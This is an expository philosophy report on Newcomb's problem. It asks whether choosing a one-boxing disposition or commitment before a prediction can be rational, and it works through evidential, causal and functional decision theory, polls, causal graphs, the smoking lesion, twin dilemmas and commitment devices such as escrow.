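# Choosing to be a one-boxer: whether a disposition can itself be a decision

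## Newcomb's problem and the question of what is being chosen

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and aims. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what the forecast was, and she wants as much money as she can get.

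| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which made it famous among philosophers. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

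Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his Scientific American column in 1973, and his *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) carried Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Nozick suggests there that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. He also closes a loophole by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to let a random event decide. The problem arises even if the predictor is only "almost certainly right" rather than infallible.

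### Two calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational act is one whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. To value an act, an evidential decision theorist asks how likely each outcome is on the supposition that the agent performs it. Say the predictor is right 90% of the time, and say that money is worth its face value. Then:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
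- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value, and it would still have the higher one if the predictor were far less accurate. If *c* is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*c* and two-boxing is worth 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*. The two are equal when *c* = 0.5005. So on EDT she should leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor beats a coin toss by more than a twentieth of a percentage point. Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same cutoff and saw no puzzle left. Nozick pointed out that the cutoff depends on treating each extra dollar as worth the same as the last, and would otherwise be different.

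Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational act is one with the best expected causal consequences. The chooser cannot now cause the million to appear or vanish, so a causal decision theorist gives it the same probability, *p*, for both acts. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends it.

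That last step uses what game theorists call dominance, the principle that if one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, one should choose it. The principle applies only when the states don't depend on which act is chosen. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she should not study, because passing without studying is more fun than passing after studying, and failing without studying is more fun than failing after studying. Her argument is bad because studying raises her chance of passing.

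The money does not depend causally on the agent's choice, but the two are probabilistically dependent, since learning that she one-boxed would make anyone more confident that the million was there. Defenders of one-boxing say this probabilistic dependence is enough to block the dominance argument. Nozick considered and rejected that answer in his first essay, and he repeats his reason in his comments in Gardner's column. He imagines a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a genetic disease, and the gene that causes it also produces a leaning toward scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should take up baseball because choosing the university would be a sign that he carries the gene. The career is evidence about the gene but has no influence on it, so the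 son should do what he prefers. By the same reasoning, the agent should take both boxes.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers another argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow this advice without hearing it.

None of this refutes the evidential side, and Nozick said so about his own example. A clear case proves little about a similar unclear one until somebody explains why the unclear one is less clear. He also corrected the many correspondents who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. A person who accepts the dominance argument expects to get $1,000 but still thinks two-boxing is right, and she has an answer to the taunt that one-boxers end up richer.

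### How people answer

Nozick wrote in 1969 that nearly everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is (quoted in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, 2009). Later polls only partly support his claim.

| Who answered | Number | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American readers, first letters, 1973 | 148 | 60% | 25% |
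| Guardian readers, 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Veritasium's audience, 2026 | over 24,000 | about two-thirds | about one-third |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists within that survey | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| US adults online, first study | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| US adults online, second study | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The Guardian and Veritasium figures come from *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video written by Yost and Mebius that the YouTube channel Veritasium released in early 2026. Both polls counted anyone who chose to answer, so their size is less impressive than it looks. The figures for philosophers come from the survey that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, another 31% of those who answered this question chose "other", and 714 of the survey's 1,785 respondents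 skipped it or said they didn't know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online discussion of the data, gives the breakdown for specialists, who favour two-boxing by more than three to one, though the group is small, at 48 people.

The last two rows are the most instructive. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) put the problem to people with no training in it, and a large majority chose one box. When they ran the study again on a different recruiting platform with two changes to the materials, a majority chose both boxes. They had added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers information about the contestant before the show, and they had tested participants' grasp of all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right.

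Greene and colleagues suspect that many people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and that spelling out the cases in which the machine errs makes them less likely to do so. Each study excluded about 70% of its recruits for failing checks, and because three things changed at once, nobody can be sure which of them caused the difference. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a popular majority for one-boxing if two extra comprehension questions may be enough to eliminate it.

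### Acts, and what lies behind them

The question in all these polls is which boxes a person would take. The reply this report examines starts from the idea that this is the wrong question. Stating that reply precisely requires a few terms, which an everyday example helps to distinguish.

A woman known for keeping her promises has told a neighbour that she will drive him to the airport at five in the morning. Driving him is an act, while her tendency to keep her promises is a disposition. That disposition is why the neighbour hasn't booked a taxi. She has it even while she is asleep, and she would still have it if she overslept once.

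A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation an agent might meet, such as "keep every promise unless someone's safety is at stake". One judges a policy as a whole, counting both the times when following it leaves her worse off and all the times when people trust her because of it.

Most honest people probably never decided to be honest. But suppose a woman let a friend down badly at twenty, resolved to change, and did. This is an adoption, meaning that she acquired a disposition or policy by her own choice at a particular time. A commitment is an adoption that makes the later act certain or nearly certain. She might achieve that by outside means, such as giving a neighbour $500 to keep if she fails to turn up as promised, or by resolve alone.

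In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing and two-boxing are acts. In this report, a one-boxer is an agent disposed to one-box, whether or not she does so on a given occasion. The difference matters because a one-boxer who took both boxes once would leave with $1,001,000 if the predictor had relied on her disposition and missed the lapse. Yost and Mebius consider a plan to be a one-boxer and then take both boxes at the last second, and raise the worry that a good enough predictor would foresee it.

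### The third reply

Many people who hear the two calculations endorse neither. They say the real decision is what kind of agent to be. The predictor filled the box or left it empty because of something about the chooser that existed before she walked in, and they think that is what is worth choosing well.

The reply is appealing after Nozick's example of the son and the gene. Nobody chooses his genes, so the son has nothing to gain by acting like a man with better ones. But a person's way of making decisions seems to be at least partly up to her, and if she can shape it before the prediction is made, she can influence what is predicted.

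John Q (2016) gives a plain version of choosing to be a one-boxer in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He first asks how likely it is that such a predictor exists. If the chance is as high as 1 in 10, he thinks he should cultivate a disposition to take only the one box. Leaving errors aside, a 1 in 10 chance of a million dollars is worth $100,000, which justifies a change of character if the change is easy. He would make this choice before any predictor had appeared, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to object to it.

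In the Veritasium video, a self-described "fervent two boxer" says three things would change his mind: a predictor that looks into the future, so that his choice causes the money to be there; repeated rounds, so that each choice builds his reputation for the next; or the chance to give his word before the prediction. In each case, his actions would help bring about the million, so he should one-box under causal decision theory (CDT) as well.

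The closing argument drops those conditions. In Yost and Mebius's script, one speaker asks which rules a person should install if she were a robot able to set her own programming. The suggested answer is a rule to act on whatever commitments it would have been good to make, had one known about the problem in advance. For Newcomb's problem, the good commitment is to one-box, so anyone who already lives by the rule is in effect committed to one-boxing, even if she had never heard of the boxes until she saw them. Another speaker says that this would convince him to one-box.

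The argument is attractive, but it blurs distinctions that the terms above draw. It moves from evaluating a policy to recommending it, and then assumes the listener has already adopted it. It also relies on a claim about reputation, that a principled person does well over the years because people so often predict one another. That is plausible, but it is an ordinary causal benefit and doesn't help an agent who will meet a predictor only once.

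It is hard to say how many people accept the reply. It persuades people on camera and comes up readily in discussion, but no poll in the table included it as an option. Someone who thinks one should become a one-boxer early but still take both boxes would have had to answer "both", or "other" in the philosophers' survey.

The reply runs together four questions, and a person can say yes to some of them and no to the rest.

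- When could anyone make such a choice? Several of Gardner's correspondents said that their answer depended on the timing. If the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. If the forecast came before that, they would take both, since their deliberation could no longer affect it.

- Can anyone make it at will? Some of those same correspondents added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick's comment was that they gave the predictor too little credit. There is a further difficulty, which is that a person who resolves to one-box while hoping to do otherwise may not have acquired the disposition at all. Wanting to be reliable doesn't make anyone reliable.

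- Does a good disposition make the later act rational? The causal decision theorist James Joyce, whom Greene and colleagues discuss, grants that it would have been better for him to be the one-boxing type. He denies that this gives him any reason to one-box once he is standing there. To get from the disposition to the act one needs what this report calls the transfer principle: if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts that express it.

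- Does it help someone who learns of the problem only after the prediction? This is the position of nearly everyone who meets the puzzle, because the usual telling puts the forecast in the past. In the video's telling the computer made its prediction before the player had heard of the boxes. If she has no suitable disposition by then, adopting one now comes too late to cause the million to be there. A defender of the reply has to show that the policy binds her all the same, or else turn to a theory such as functional decision theory (FDT), on which one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

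## What the predictor reads: character, state of mind, intention and act

The usual telling of Newcomb's problem leaves out how the predictor makes its predictions. Nozick's student from another planet measures brains, but a predictor could also read the chooser's old diaries, talk to people who knew her at school, or watch her hand for the first twitch. These methods might all work equally well, but whether she would benefit from being a one-boxer depends on which one the predictor uses.

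An act comes at the end of a chain of causes. A person's character, meaning her standing dispositions, shapes her state of mind on the day, including what she believes about the boxes and how much the extra $1,000 tempts her. She then deliberates and forms an intention, which causes her to take one box or both. A predictor has to get its information from somewhere on this chain, or from something causally connected to it.

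Reuben Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran classifies Newcomb problems by the causal structure behind the correlation between act and outcome. On Easwaran's approach, decision theories differ over where in that structure one should imagine making a change. The approach uses graphs and interventions, two tools from the study of causation.

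### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a point, or node, for each variable. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the amount of money in a box or whether a person smokes. An arrow runs from one node to another when the first variable directly causes the second, and no path of arrows may lead back to where it started.

Causal graphs are useful because they limit which variables can be correlated. As a first approximation, if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, illustrates this with Moriah, who wants to be a zombie for Halloween and thinks the costume needs yellowish skin. She knows that people with yellowish skin are more often tired, because iron deficiency causes both. If she found one morning that her skin had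 turned yellow, she should expect to feel tired, but dyeing it yellow herself gives her no reason to expect that.

When Moriah dyes her skin yellow, she is intervening, which means setting a variable independently of its usual causes. To work out the effects of an intervention, we delete every arrow that points into the variable, give it the chosen value, and follow the remaining arrows downstream. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop this method, writes the intervention as *do*(X = x). For Moriah, P(tired | yellow) is higher than P(tired), but P(tired | *do*(yellow)) equals P(tired).

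If a variable has no arrows pointing into it, setting it deletes nothing from the graph, so setting it and learning its value give the same probabilities for everything else.

### Stepping in at each link

Suppose the predictor scans the chooser's brain on Monday and she chooses on Tuesday. In the causal graph, arrows run from her character to her state of mind, then to her intention, and then to her act. A second path branches off at her state of mind and runs through the scan to the prediction, and then to the contents of the opaque box. Both paths end at the money she takes home. No arrow connects the act and the prediction in either direction. They match because both come from the same state of mind.

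The last link in the chain is the act itself. If somebody seizes her wrist on Tuesday and makes her take one box or both, her act no longer depends on her intention. Monday's scan is unaffected, so the chance of the million is the same either way, and she is $1,000 better off with both boxes. This is the causal decision theorist's calculation, and it explains why setting the act favours two-boxing.

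One link further up, a hypnotist could plant an intention in her on Tuesday morning. The scan is over by then, so the sum does not change. It would change if the predictor worked later, say with a machine that detected her intention as it formed and filled the box in the half-second before her hand moved. Planting the intention to one-box would then bring about the million. (Whether she could form an intention for the sake of a reward attached to the intention alone is the subject of the toxin puzzle.)

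A change to her state of mind on Sunday affects both the scan and her act. If the change inclines her to take one box, she will probably do so, and the scan will probably show that she is going to. The same is true of a change to her character, as long as it comes before the scan. If the scan tells the two types apart 90% of the time and people act in character, being a one-boxer is worth $900,000 and being a two-boxer is worth $101,000. Evidential decision theory gave the same figures for the acts. They match because no arrows lead into character in this graph, so setting her character gives the same probabilities as learning it. A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation too, because here her character helps to cause the prediction.

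It would be best to intervene twice, making her a one-boxer on Sunday and moving her hand to both boxes on Tuesday. That is worth 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, which is $1,000 more than if she took only one box. So the two verdicts don't contradict each other, though Easwaran suggests that they may belong to different notions of rationality. But a person has to make both changes herself. If she plans in advance to take both boxes, the plan is part of her state of mind on Monday, and a good scan will find it.

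MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe experiments that would in principle measure these effects. One could randomly assign an act to each of many similar people, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. In Newcomb's problem, the million would then turn up about equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, and the two-boxers would end up about $1,000 ahead on average. If one instead randomly assigned people decision rules before the scan, the group with the one-boxing rule would end up far richer. Anyone who mistakes one experiment's result for the other's will think that either the one-boxers or the two-boxers have made an elementary mistake.

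### Cases where a better character would not help

In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher considered, without endorsing it, the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer and that people's genes cause both the smoking and the cancer. Philosophers call the resulting decision problem the smoking lesion, because some versions replace the gene with a brain lesion. The agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. According to causal decision theory, she should smoke, because smoking does her no harm. According to evidential decision theory, she has a reason to abstain if smoking is still evidence of the gene given everything else she knows.

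In the smoking lesion, the gene influences both her character and her risk of cancer. Suppose that at eighteen she turns herself into someone who doesn't care for cigarettes. She still has the genes she was born with, so her risk of cancer is the same, and she has only given up a pleasure. In the brain-scan version of Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a state that her character helps cause, so changing her character can affect whether she gets it.

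If one looks only at the act, however, both graphs have a common cause and no arrow between the act and what she cares about. This is why Nozick's example of the son with the dangerous gene is a good argument for taking both boxes but a poor one against becoming a one-boxer. The details also matter, because if an anxious temperament led people to smoke and also wore down their health by some other route, therapy at eighteen might save a life.

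*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) draws the line elsewhere, at interference with the agent's decision. It holds that cases with a gene are equivalent to a story in which the predictor makes her forecasts come true by interfering, whereas in the real Newcomb problem she only predicts. This has some merit, since a gene influences a choice rather than reading it. But a gene that makes cigarettes attractive seems to leave a person about as free to deliberate as a strict upbringing does, and an upbringing is the sort of thing a predictor would want to know about. It seems safer to distinguish cases by where the path to the outcome begins.

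Many evidential decision theorists also want to say she should smoke, and they rely on what Ellery Eells's readers call the tickle defence. If the gene affects her choice, it does so by giving her certain beliefs and desires. Once she has noticed her craving, lighting a cigarette gives her no more evidence about her genes. The same reasoning can apply to the boxes. If she could read her own state of mind as well as the scanner can, her act would give her no further evidence about the prediction. Eells, though an evidential decision theorist, recommended two-boxing.

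A commenter on Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a predictor that looks only at the chooser's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question. A blue dot has always gone with a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes. The predictor has never been wrong. But if a woman with a blue dot makes herself into a one-boxer, her dot will still be blue, so the predictor will leave the opaque box empty and she will get nothing.

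Anyone who advises people to become one-boxers faces a difficulty, because the chooser is usually told only about the predictor's record of accuracy. Even a perfect record doesn't show that being a one-boxer would earn her more money. She also needs some reason to think that the predictor's evidence would have been different if her disposition had been different.

Correlations can arise without a common cause. Stern gives an example that he says Easwaran's classification omits. On Muggsy's planet, one gene disposes people to smoke, another disposes them to get lung cancer, and either gene makes people short. Muggsy knows that he is short. If he smokes, he probably has the smoking gene, which would explain his height and so makes the cancer gene less likely. He therefore has an evidential reason to smoke, although he dislikes smoking and neither smoking nor becoming disposed to smoke would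 improve his health.

### Twins

A shared character raises a different problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player most prefers defecting while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects. In the twin version, the players are duplicates of each other. MacDermott and colleagues use two programs with identical source code, but two people with exactly the same character would also work.

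Each player can be confident that her twin will do whatever she does. Her act does not cause her twin's, so she should defect according to causal decision theory, but according to evidential decision theory she should cooperate, because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

Choosing a cooperative character helps a twin only if the choice changes the common source of both twins' characters. If she makes only herself cooperative, the other twin will defect against her, and she will get the worst outcome. Parents who bring up both twins to cooperate, or a programmer who edits the code before copying it, would make both players better off.

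| Case | What links her act to the outcome | Does setting her act change the outcome for the other variable? | Does setting her character change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a brain scan | Her state of mind | No | Yes, before the scan |
| Newcomb with a forehead dot | A brain defect | No | No |
| Smoking lesion | A gene upstream of character | No | No |
| Muggsy's genes | His knowledge that he is short | No | No |
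| Twins, one of whom changes | Their common origin | No | No |
| Twins whose common origin changes | Their common origin | No | Yes |

(The "other variable" is the million in the first two rows, cancer in the next two, and the twin's act in the last two.)

### Giving the policy its own node

Salamon asks which node an agent should imagine setting when it works out what would happen if it acted differently. One kind of agent sets "my action". It has to treat the prediction as independent of its choice, so it two-boxes. Another kind sets "my innards", the physical circuitry between its sensory inputs and its actions. Different innards would have led to a different scan, so this agent one-boxes.

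A third kind of agent sets the output of the abstract computation that it carries out, wherever that computation occurs. Salamon follows Eliezer Yudkowsky here, whose proposal was a forerunner of FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claims that his proposal yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent that sets its innards will cooperate only where its innards physically cause the other player to cooperate, but an agent that sets the output of its computation will also cooperate with a duplicate on the far side of the world.

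Salamon rightly puts "choose" in quotation marks when she writes of agents choosing their innards, because by Tuesday the scan has already recorded the innards the agent had on Monday. Her calculation evaluates policies by ranking the circuitry an agent might have had, but it doesn't describe anyone acquiring a policy.

MacDermott and colleagues develop the idea more systematically. In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, the rule that fixes how the variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is in effect her policy when she has only one decision to make. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her rule to her act and another from her rule to the mechanism behind the prediction.

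With U for how well she does, D for her act, R for her rule and "obs" for anything she has observed, the theories maximise different expected values:

- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, obs]
- Causal decision theory: E[U | *do*(D = d), obs]
- Causal decision theory applied to policies: E[U | *do*(R = r)]

The last formula leaves out what she has observed, because she has to evaluate a policy without assuming that the million is already there. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in one of them only if it expected her to take just that box on seeing it full. If she can see the million, her act gives her no new evidence about it, so even evidential decision theory favours taking both boxes.

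This version also shows why the predictor must read the chooser's rule and not just her act. If the predictor filled the box if and only if it expected her to one-box, a contrary chooser could make every prediction false by taking both boxes when the box is full and only that box when it is empty. The difficulty disappears if the predictor instead predicts what she would do on seeing a full box. The contrary chooser would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing.

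| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal, applied to policies | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causal decision theorist who evaluates policies instead of acts will one-box, but she still defects against her twin (third row), because her policy doesn't cause her twin's. To recommend cooperation, FDT needs the further idea that her twin's policy follows logically from hers, so she sets both when she sets her own.

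MacDermott and colleagues concede that this idea has a serious problem. We know roughly how to find out what happens when people have different rules, by giving them different rules and watching, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observation would establish the results of a purely logical intervention. One-boxing in the brain-scan case doesn't require a logical intervention.

### Whether the two arguments need different models

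David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that the dispute over Newcomb's problem comes from sloppy modelling. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* they use just two variables, the choice *y* and the prediction *g*, and point out that there are two ways to break up their joint probability:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*) = P(*y* | *g*) P(*g*)

A character called Fearful uses the first, in which the predictor fixes how well the predictions match the choices, P(*g* | *y*), and Fearful fixes only the probability of each choice, P(*y*). He therefore takes one box. A character called Realist uses the second. He thinks he can choose with any probabilities he likes, regardless of the prediction, while the predictor fixes only the probability of each prediction, P(*g*), so he takes both boxes.

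Wolpert and Benford prove that the two pictures cannot both hold. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about each type of chooser, and half of all choosers take one box, then 90% of the people it expected to one-box do so, against 10% of those it expected to two-box. The choice therefore varies with the prediction, contrary to what Realist assumed. The same contradiction arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless everyone makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the problem as usually stated is not properly posed, and that each answer is correct for its own game.

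The proof is sound, but Realist is not a fair portrait of a causal decision theorist, who accepts that choices and predictions are statistically dependent. She explains the dependence by a common cause, the chooser's state of mind, which a model with only two variables leaves out. Once the graph includes it, P(*g* | *y*) can be arbitrarily high while P(*g* | *do*(*y*)) stays equal to P(*g*), without inconsistency.

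Wolpert and Benford also note that their analysis would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, even if the predictor just watched the player choose. They count this as a merit. Two-boxers would disagree, since they would all take one box if they knew that someone would fill it after seeing them do so.

The remaining worry is that the chooser may not be entitled to both of her beliefs about herself. She believes that the predictor is right about people like her, but she also reasons as if her own choice came from outside the graph, where the predictor's evidence has no bearing on it.

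### Whether a choice is an intervention

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether a person who decides is intervening. On their view, everyone can calculate expected value in the evidential way, and causal decision theorists get a different answer because they treat the decision as an intervention. Pearl thinks that agents should always regard themselves as intervening. Stern argues that whether they should depends on the details one adds to the case.

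Her intention counts as an intervention only if it causes her act independently of whatever the predictor read. Suppose first that the predictor is perfect, meaning that act and prediction match in every possible case, not just every actual one. Then no such independent cause can exist, because if her deliberation could change her act without changing the predictor's evidence, the predictor would be wrong in some possible cases. She can influence the outcome only through her earlier behaviour, and Stern says that she must in effect set herself to one-box before the prediction.

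The chooser isn't independent of the predictor just because it can be wrong. Stern imagines a predictor that is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The chooser can't control the weather, so she can't make herself one of the exceptions. Nor can she if the errors are pure chance. Stern thinks that in both cases the chooser should use the evidential calculation, which gives an expected $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both.

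Often she won't know where the errors come from. Stern considers a rule that averages the two calculations, weighted by how confident she is that she is intervening. If the predictor is 95% accurate, this rule favours two-boxing only if her confidence is above 899/900, or about 99.9%. He rejects the rule because it can give weight to correlations the agent knows are irrelevant. If Moriah suspected that her love of Halloween caused her choice, the rule would have her worry about iron deficiency as well. His own proposal uses what her *intention* is correlated with under each causal hypothesis she takes seriously. Still, the 899/900 threshold is a fair indication of how sure a two-boxer has to be if her case depends on being an exception.

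Stern thinks a chooser who can't intervene still has a decision to make. J. L. Mackie said something like the opposite about the perfect predictor, and Stern sides with Michael Dummett's reply to him. Somebody wavering between one box and two gets no help from the thought that a psychologist already knows what she will do. She still has to make up her mind, and as long as she will do whatever she decides, her decision rules out one of the possibilities that were open as far as she knew.

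This seems right to me only as a point about deliberation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why it may not settle which boxes to take.

 

Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, agrees that a genuine choice need not be an intervention. A predictor may be fallible because it has imperfect access to the causes of an agent's choice, even though those causes fully determine what she does. She then has no way of intervening, but she still chooses, as a robot does when its program selects an action. Or the predictor may be fallible because random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes move her hand. Those fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, but they are not her doing.

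Schwarz concludes that causal decision theory can do without interventions. On Tuesday the chooser can go back to the original causal calculation, which treats the full box and the empty box as two hypotheses about how things stand and doesn't require her to be an exception to anything. So Stern's argument defeats only those two-boxers who rely on the claim that every choice is an intervention.

This dispute does less to weaken the case for changing one's character before the scan. Suppose a woman resolves on Sunday to become a one-boxer. Her resolve may come from a stubbornness she got from her grandmother, in which case it is not an intervention in the technical sense. It still helps cause the state of mind that the scanner finds on Monday, and through it the million. The origins of her resolve would matter if they affected the prediction by some other route, for instance if the predictor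 had skipped the scan and relied on an interview with her grandmother years earlier. Her resolve on Sunday would then come after the reading and, like her act on Tuesday, could not affect what is in the box.

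## Committing to one-box before the prediction is made

Suppose a woman learns on Sunday that a predictor will scan her brain on Monday and offer her the two boxes on Tuesday. In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess argued that the problem has two stages, and that what a person should do depends on which stage they are in. The early stage lasts until the predictor has all the information it will use. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's paradox* notes that if this information includes a brain scan, the early stage cannot end before the scan is taken. During this stage the woman can influence the prediction, so Burgess thinks she should commit herself to one-boxing. Afterwards she can't, and he thinks the rational act is to take both boxes.

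His case for two-boxing on Tuesday depends on what she knows at the time. The $900,000 that evidential decision theory (EDT) assigns to one-boxing relies on evidence she doesn't have while deliberating and would have only if she had already taken one box. On the evidence she does have, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever that evidence implies about the million.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. He finds the same feature in the toxin puzzle, where a reward depends on the intention alone. A good scan would detect a plan to commit to one-boxing on Sunday and then take both boxes on Tuesday. Anyone who follows his advice on Sunday therefore needs a commitment that will last until Tuesday, even though she would have no reason to one-box then if she were choosing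 afresh.

Causal decision theory (CDT) also recommends committing on Sunday, because making a commitment is an act like any other, and this one has a very good consequence. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved, as an aid to dieting, the ability to make resolutions that they later carry out automatically, with no chance to reconsider. If one of them resolves to one-box before the predictor examines him, his resolution causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Yudkowsky says every decision theory recommends making this resolution, though a causal decision theorist will later wish he could have the other box as well.

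Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends committing to one box on Sunday but taking both on Tuesday, which may seem odd for a single theory. The recommendation changes because the scan is over by Tuesday. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted, but the woman with the boxes expects no such change. On both days she would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000. Yudkowsky presents this defence of CDT fairly but does not accept it. He points out that people who settled on one box last week and people who did so ten seconds ago have done equally well, so he doubts that a good theory should distinguish between them by when they decided. Causal decision theorists answer that only the early deciders did anything to bring the money about.

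### What a commitment is worth

Let *a* be the chance that the predictor will expect her to one-box if she commits, and *b* the chance that it will expect this if she doesn't. Let *k* be the cost of committing. Suppose that she will take one box if she has committed and both if she hasn't. Then:

- Committing is worth *a* × $1,000,000 − *k*
- Not committing is worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She should commit if (*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + *k*. The $1,000 is the amount in the visible box, which a committed one-boxer gives up.

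The predictor needn't be very good. Say that *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2, and that a lawyer charges $5,000 to draw up a binding contract. Committing is then worth $695,000, and not committing is worth $201,000. Committing would still be worth more if the lawyer charged $498,000.

If committing is free, it is worthwhile for her whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of people, that means an accuracy above 50.05%, the same cutoff at which EDT begins to recommend one-boxing on the day. So before the prediction, the two theories agree about when the million is worth pursuing. They differ over whether she needs a commitment to pursue it, because an evidential decision theorist facing an opaque box will take it alone anyway and has no reason to pay for a commitment.

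The chances *a* and *b* have to measure what her commitment would cause. If the predictor looks only at something she can't change, like the dot on the forehead, *a* and *b* are equal and committing gains her nothing. They are also equal once the predictor has finished gathering its information, so by this calculation even a free commitment on Tuesday loses her $1,000. The same rule therefore gives both of Burgess's answers.

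A commitment to one-box is worth making only if the predictor can distinguish it from a claim to have made one. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an alien whose brain scanner has broken. The alien asks a man whether he is a one-boxer, and will fill the boxes according to his answer and then leave for good. The man calls two decision theorists, a one-boxer and a two-boxer. Both tell him to say he is a one-boxer and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000, a trick that would fail if the scanner worked.

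### Binding from outside and from within

The simplest way to make a commitment hold is to change what the later act will cost. On Sunday the woman could put $1,001 in escrow, with instructions to return it only if she takes the opaque box alone. Counting the deposit as lost if she takes both, Tuesday's choice becomes:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
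| She takes both boxes | $999,999 | −$1 |

One-boxing now pays a dollar more in both columns, so a causal decision theorist will one-box on Tuesday and think it rational. She gets her deposit back, so the arrangement costs her only the agent's fee.

A bet with a friend is less secure. Suppose she promises to pay the friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. On Tuesday she can offer him $500 to cancel the bet. If he agrees, each of them ends up $500 richer than if she had taken one box, because she gains the $1,000 in the visible box and gives him half. A predictor who knows them both may foresee the deal and leave the opaque box empty. The escrow agent must therefore be someone who will not release her, even if everyone would prefer it on the day.

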